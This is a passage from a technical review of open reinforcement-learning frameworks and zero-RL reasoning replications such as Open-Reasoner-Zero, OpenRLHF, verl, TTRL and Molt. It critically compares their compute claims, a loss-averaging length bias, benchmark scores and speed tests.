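Smaller models scored much lower on AIME 2024, with 17.9 for the 7B model, 3.5 for the 1.5B and 1.0 for the 0.5B. The NeurIPS version reports that the recipe also works in other training domains and model families without changes to the algorithm. This would partly answer the objection that open replications depend on Qwen, though the main results all use Qwen2.5.

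### "A tenth of the training steps"

ORZ's best-known claim is that it matched DeepSeek's model with a tenth of the training steps, but ORZ's steps were much larger. Each one used 8,192 responses. DeepSeek used 512 per step, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, according to an appendix in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

ORZ-32B trained for 1,200 steps, generating about 9.8 million responses. With ten times as many steps, DeepSeek would have generated about 6.1 million. By this count, ORZ needed 60% more responses than DeepSeek.

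The claim does hold for updates to the actor. DeepSeek also generated 8,192 responses at a time, but split them into 16 portions and updated the model after each one, whereas ORZ made a single update from the same number. Fewer, larger updates may be more stable, but they don't reduce the computing power needed for training, because most of it goes into generating and processing the responses. ORZ also had to train a 32B critic, which GRPO doesn't need. However, DeepSeek allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, so its responses may have required more computation on average. The published figures aren't enough to determine which run used less computing power.

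### From the first release to the 14B model

The claim had changed since the first release. In the February notes, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote that ORZ-32B beat DeepSeek's model on GPQA Diamond with a thirtieth of the training steps. They were still extending the training and did not claim the same for AIME or MATH-500.

The second release, on 31 March, expanded the data from 57,000 problems to 129,000. Most of the new problems came from OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection from Hugging Face's R1 replication project. The team also released 0.5B and 1.5B models and the critics for all four sizes, so other researchers can examine the critics' predictions directly.

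The 32B model now had a second training stage. The team selected 13,000 problems that the model had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts during the first 1,100 steps, then trained it on them for another 100 steps while gradually lowering the learning rate.

In June the team used the same hard problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so this was not zero RL. The run tested whether the recipe could improve a model that already reasoned at length. After 300 steps, the model's score rose from 69.7 to 75.2 on AIME 2024 and from 49.1 to 60.0 on AIME 2025. It gained less than 2 points on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The team says the new model surpasses DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, which is true on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The two tie on AIME 2025, and the larger model leads on GPQA Diamond, 62.1 to 60.4.

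### How the code can favor long wrong answers

ORZ's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Hu and colleagues present this growth and the rising scores as a reproduction of what DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues found a flaw in the training code that could cause some of the growth in length without any improvement in reasoning.

PPO's objective adds up the terms for all the tokens in a response. The code instead takes their average, which divides the sum by the response's length $|o|$:

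$$\text{PPO as defined: } \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \ell_t \qquad\qquad \text{as implemented: } \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the clipped term for token $t$. Suppose two wrong responses, one with 500 tokens and one with 5,000, have an advantage of −1 at every token. Under the averaged version, each token in the longer response gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. Among correct responses, averaging favors short ones. The overall effect depends on the mix of correct and wrong responses, but when a model often fails, the weaker penalty on long wrong responses can make its responses longer.

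Liu and colleagues found this averaging in all five codebases they checked: OpenRLHF, Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zero, Hugging Face's TRL and ByteDance's verl. The practice is older than GRPO, whose published formula includes the same division. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where averaging is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length, fixes the problem.

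The Dr. GRPO experiment compared ordinary GRPO with the corrected version on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer under both at first. They kept growing under ordinary GRPO after reward gains had slowed, but leveled off under Dr. GRPO. The corrected version also made wrong responses much shorter without reducing accuracy. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the length correction. Nor does it show how much of the growth in ORZ's response length came from the length bias, since ORZ used PPO with a critic and much larger models.

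ORZ's other evidence for better reasoning is a count of responses that contain words such as "wait" or "recheck". Throughout training, correct responses with these words were longer than the average response. But a long response has more chances to contain any given word, so this pattern would appear even if the rechecking did no good. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, used such phrases before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used them more often, but the responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

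## March 2025 to late 2026: forks, moves to verl and OpenRLHF's later development

Open-Reasoner-Zero reused parts of OpenRLHF in a new codebase. Other groups forked the framework and added what they needed. Some early users moved to verl, the open-source version of ByteDance's HybridFlow framework.

### Forks for images and multiple agents

According to OpenRLHF's news list, LMM-R1, a fork from February 2025, was meant to reproduce R1 on tasks that combine text with other media. Hu and colleagues (2025) also name MM-Eureka as a multimodal framework built on OpenRLHF. Images complicate every stage of training because vLLM needs the image to generate a response, and the actor and reference model also need it to compute the probability of each token.

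The same paper lists the lack of vision support as a limitation of OpenRLHF. The developers explain that a community project without dedicated funding can be slow to add features. Version 0.10 added vision in April 2026, 14 months after LMM-R1. That version can also train a model over several turns with a new image after each action, such as a screenshot of the result.

MARTI, a fork of OpenRLHF from May 2025, trains several language-model agents that work together. It runs the agents' exchanges centrally and distributes the training of their models. Training several agents is harder than ordinary zero RL because a reward for the final answer has to be divided among models that each wrote only part of the exchange.

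### HKUST's SimpleRL-Zoo

On 24 March 2025 the HKUST group released SimpleRL-Zoo, for which it trained ten base models. The group had switched from OpenRLHF and PPO to verl and GRPO. At each step a model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems.

Zeng and colleagues found that the difficulty of the problems had to match the model's ability. They made three sets of about 8,000 problems each and gave the easiest to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Under GRPO a weak model learns little from hard problems, because it often gets all eight responses wrong. The group also avoided rewards for formatting, because a strict rule about boxed answers reduced exploration in models that could not yet follow it.

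The most useful results come from models outside the Qwen family, since random rewards had also raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mistral-Small-24B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.6 to 49.6. Checking and backtracking, nearly absent from its responses before training, appeared in about half of them afterward, by GPT-4o's count. Llama-3.1-8B improved less evenly, from 39.7 to 79.2 on grade-school problems but only from 13.6 to 23.0 on MATH-500. It solved no AIME problems in a single run before or after training.

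The group also tested whether training only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. If so, the untrained model should catch up when given many attempts at each problem. With up to 128 attempts, the trained Mistral-Small-24B still led its untrained version by 13 to 30 points. This is better evidence of new ability than a single-attempt score, though it comes from only two small sets of competition problems. A base model would also lose points on this test if it often failed to finish its answer in a usable form.

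Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (RL) made Mistral-Small-24B worse. Its average score after RL was 49.6 with no fine-tuning, 48.2 with 10 steps and 34.0 with 4,000. In January the same group had found a small benefit from a fine-tuning stage that used long worked solutions to mathematics problems. This time it used a general instruction dataset, so the kind of data probably matters a lot.

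### Why the two HKUST runs can't compare the frameworks

Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears in both of the group's projects, which makes it tempting to compare OpenRLHF with verl directly:

| | January 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and algorithm | OpenRLHF, PPO | verl, GRPO |
| Hardware | 32 A100s | 16 H100s |
| Training time | about 36 hours | about 15 hours |
| GPU-hours | about 1,150 | about 240 |
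| MATH-500 before training | 52.4 | 63.6 |
| MATH-500 after training | 77.2 | 80.2 |

The March run used about a fifth as many GPU-hours, but an H100 can do roughly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A100, and GRPO needs no critic. The March time is a round figure for about 100 steps on any of the 7B or 14B models, and the two runs may not have processed the same number of responses. Any of these differences could hide or exaggerate an effect of the framework.

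The scores are also hard to compare. The final score was 3 points higher in March, but training added less, 16.6 points against 24.8, because the same untrained weights scored 11.2 points higher in the March test. In March the group also tested the untrained model by always taking the most probable token, but tested the trained model by sampling from the likelier tokens. Even without these problems, the 3-point difference on 500 questions is only slightly more than one standard error.

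Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both PPO and GRPO under the SimpleRL-Zoo settings. The two runs ended with similar accuracy and response length, with GRPO slightly ahead, so the change of algorithm probably explains little of the difference in scores. Measuring the framework's effect would require running the same algorithm on the same data and GPUs in both OpenRLHF and verl.

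### TTRL changes framework within a month

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains a model on test questions without using their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model write 64 responses to each question and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then trained on 32 of the responses with an ordinary rule-based reward. If 30 of the 64 responses end in 12, 20 in 15 and the rest in other numbers, each response ending in 12 earns 1 and the others earn 0. If the right answer is 15, the rewards are wrong for the 50 responses ending in 12 or 15, but still right for the other 14.

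PRIME-RL released the first TTRL code on 24 April 2025 and a new implementation on verl on 23 May, according to the news log in its code repository, *TTRL* (2025). The log gives no reason for the change. SourcePulse's *TTRL by PRIME-RL*, a third-party summary of the repository, describes the April code as a preview version based on OpenRLHF and mentions a plan to add TTRL to both frameworks. By August, users of the project's verl code could turn TTRL on with a single setting.

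The headline improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 also changed, from 159% in SourcePulse to 211% in the later paper. The preview code reached 43.3 in two of three runs, and a 159% rise to that score implies a starting score of about 16.7. The later figures are 12.9 before training and 40.2 after. Both gains are about 27 points, so the higher percentage comes mainly from the lower starting score and isn't evidence that verl trained the model better.

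### Rival speed tests

In 2024, HybridFlow's developers reported that their system was faster than OpenRLHF. OpenRLHF did not yet have co-location, so the result is a poor guide to the speed of later versions.

Hu and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2025. They compared OpenRLHF 0.8.5 with verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs, using models DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table shows verl's time per step divided by OpenRLHF's, calculated from their timings, so a figure above 1 means OpenRLHF was faster.

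| Model size | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | Geometric mean | Mean stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

OpenRLHF was faster in all 12 comparisons, but the averages in the paper are wrong. The stated mean for the 14B model, 1.68, is higher than any of the four ratios it is supposed to average. OpenRLHF's correct average advantage is about 15%, 18% and 39%.

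Hu and colleagues also write that the speed advantage grows with model size and response length. It does grow with length for the 14B model, but for the 7B model it peaks at 2K tokens and nearly disappears at 8K, the length closest to real reasoning training. They credit part of the speedup to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but they used it in both frameworks, so it can't explain the difference.

The test used one machine and processed one sequence at a time on each GPU during training to avoid running out of memory. A large cluster with bigger batches could give a different ranking. The developers acknowledge that OpenRLHF may not match the peak speed of specialized industrial frameworks. Each test favored the framework of the people who ran it, who knew their own system's settings best. The 2025 figures are therefore good evidence for little more than the claim that OpenRLHF was competitive with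 verl on a single machine in mid-2025.

### A new controller and asynchronous training

In April 2025 OpenRLHF's developers rewrote the code around a single controller, the design that Open-Reasoner-Zero had adopted two months earlier. In May they added asynchronous training and an interface for agents that act over several turns. For this interface, the user writes one function that starts a task and another that takes the model's latest action and returns feedback, a reward, and whether the task is over.

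Asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy, but the actor learns from responses generated by an older version of itself. By default, OpenRLHF lets only one batch wait in the queue. A more aggressive setting pauses vLLM mid-response, copies in the new weights and resumes, so part of a response may come from one version of the model and the rest from the next.

Importance sampling partly corrects for this. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the token's weight in the update is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ greatly. The developers still recommend co-located, synchronous training for research and for testing new recipes, and asynchronous training once a recipe is known to work.

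### REINFORCE++-baseline and who uses it

The project now recommends REINFORCE++-baseline for reasoning tasks. It differs from GRPO in dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of within each group of responses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}\big(r - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r)\big)}$$

Suppose a batch has two problems with eight responses each, and the model solves the first problem once and the second four times. Under GRPO, the one correct response to the first problem gets an advantage of 2.65, and each correct response to the second gets 1.00. Under REINFORCE++-baseline, these advantages are 2.06 and 1.18. The rare success still counts for more, but by a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.65. This makes training less sensitive to a single lucky or badly graded response.

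In their news list, OpenRLHF's maintainers cite several projects as support for the method, but a project can use the algorithm without using the framework. They describe the method behind Magistral, a set of reasoning models from the French company Mistral, only as "quite similar", and credit a project called ScaleRL with validating the algorithm in large-scale training. The only reasoning model in the list's 2026 entries is ProRL V2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with REINFORCE++-baseline. OpenRLHF includes a script for ProRL V2's recipe, so its users can run that kind of training, but the script doesn't establish which framework was used to train the original model.

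### Molt and the limits of DeepSpeed

By 2026 many of the strongest open models were *mixture-of-experts* models with hundreds of billions of parameters. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes OpenRLHF's inefficiency in training the largest ones to DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3, which divides a model's storage among GPUs but not its computation. Each GPU must still assemble every full layer before using it, including experts that few of its tokens need. *Expert parallelism* instead keeps each expert on its own GPU and sends the tokens there.

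Jian Hu, the first author of the OpenRLHF papers, also led the work on Molt at Nvidia. OpenRLHF's package page presents Molt as a new backend for OpenRLHF, but the Molt paper describes a separate framework that "originated" from OpenRLHF, has its own code and replaces DeepSpeed with a different training library. The paper's description fits better, since Molt has its own repository and training loop.

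OpenRLHF's documentation includes settings for splitting individual layers and long sequences across GPUs, the second through ring attention, although the paper's comparison table lists it as supporting neither. The documentation does not include expert parallelism, which matters most of the three for these models.

On a 30B mixture-of-experts model, Molt reached 92% of the throughput of slime, a framework that trains with Nvidia's Megatron. In another test, asynchronous training completed 12,000 updates of a 1.5B model in 68.6 hours, compared with 164.8 hours for synchronous training. Accuracy midway through was almost the same. The largest run trained GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, for 28 updates. The average reward stayed level, so the run shows that Molt can operate at that size but does not yet show that it can improve such a model.

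### FlashREINFORCE: one response per problem

GRPO and REINFORCE++-baseline must wait for every response to a prompt before they can compute an advantage. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the wait by generating one response per prompt and subtracting the whole batch's mean reward from each response's reward. This is close to the original REINFORCE++, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If 32 of 128 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The drawback is that a correct response to an easy problem gets the same advantage as a correct response to a hard one.

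The method also discards any response whose token probabilities have changed too much, on average, since the model wrote it. OpenRLHF added FlashREINFORCE in September 2026, but the paper's own code is in Molt's repository, so the paper's experiments are not evidence that anyone used OpenRLHF.

In a controlled test on DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, using 128 problems with one response each gave accuracy within half a point of using 32 problems with four responses each. On the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for the best published result that another team had obtained with verl, and it used half as many responses. This second comparison is less controlled because the training set-ups differed.

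FlashREINFORCE averages the loss within each response, dividing by the response's length. Liu and colleagues had criticized this division for favoring long wrong answers, but Hu and colleagues found that giving every token equal weight was worse in their setting. If a correct response has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 3,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, equal token weighting gives the wrong response three times as much influence. When the team switched to equal weighting, responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. Both findings can be right, because Liu and colleagues studied GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. Those responses often have similar lengths, so their positive and negative weights roughly cancel. OpenRLHF now offers both kinds of averaging and gives tokens equal weight by default.

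### Zero RL at a trillion parameters

The largest zero-RL run among these projects used a framework called AReaL instead of OpenRLHF. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts base model, with 63 billion parameters active for each token. They used 320 H200 GPUs, with Megatron for training, SGLang for generation and AReaL to coordinate them.

After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2 on AIME 2026 and 89.1 on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero had scored 77.9. Its base model was different from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's and larger, so the training method alone doesn't explain the higher score. The team then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened versions of the trained model's own correct solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, which raised the AIME 2026 score to 92.5. The later model is therefore not zero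 RL in the strict sense, although no human wrote the solutions it was fine-tuned on.

Some of the team's choices differ from those that worked in the smaller replications. Open-Reasoner-Zero had learned fastest with no KL penalty, but in Tang and colleagues' tests on a related 104B model, removing the penalty caused the reward to collapse. One likely reason is that they split each batch into 16 updates. Open-Reasoner-Zero made a single actor update per batch, so its model could drift less from the version that generated the responses.

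Another collapse occurred because the generation and training software gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. The errors built up until training failed within about 800 steps. Training became stable when the team took the old probability from SGLang and the new one from Megatron, so that their ratio accounted for the mismatch. OpenRLHF has a similar correction for differences between vLLM and DeepSpeed.
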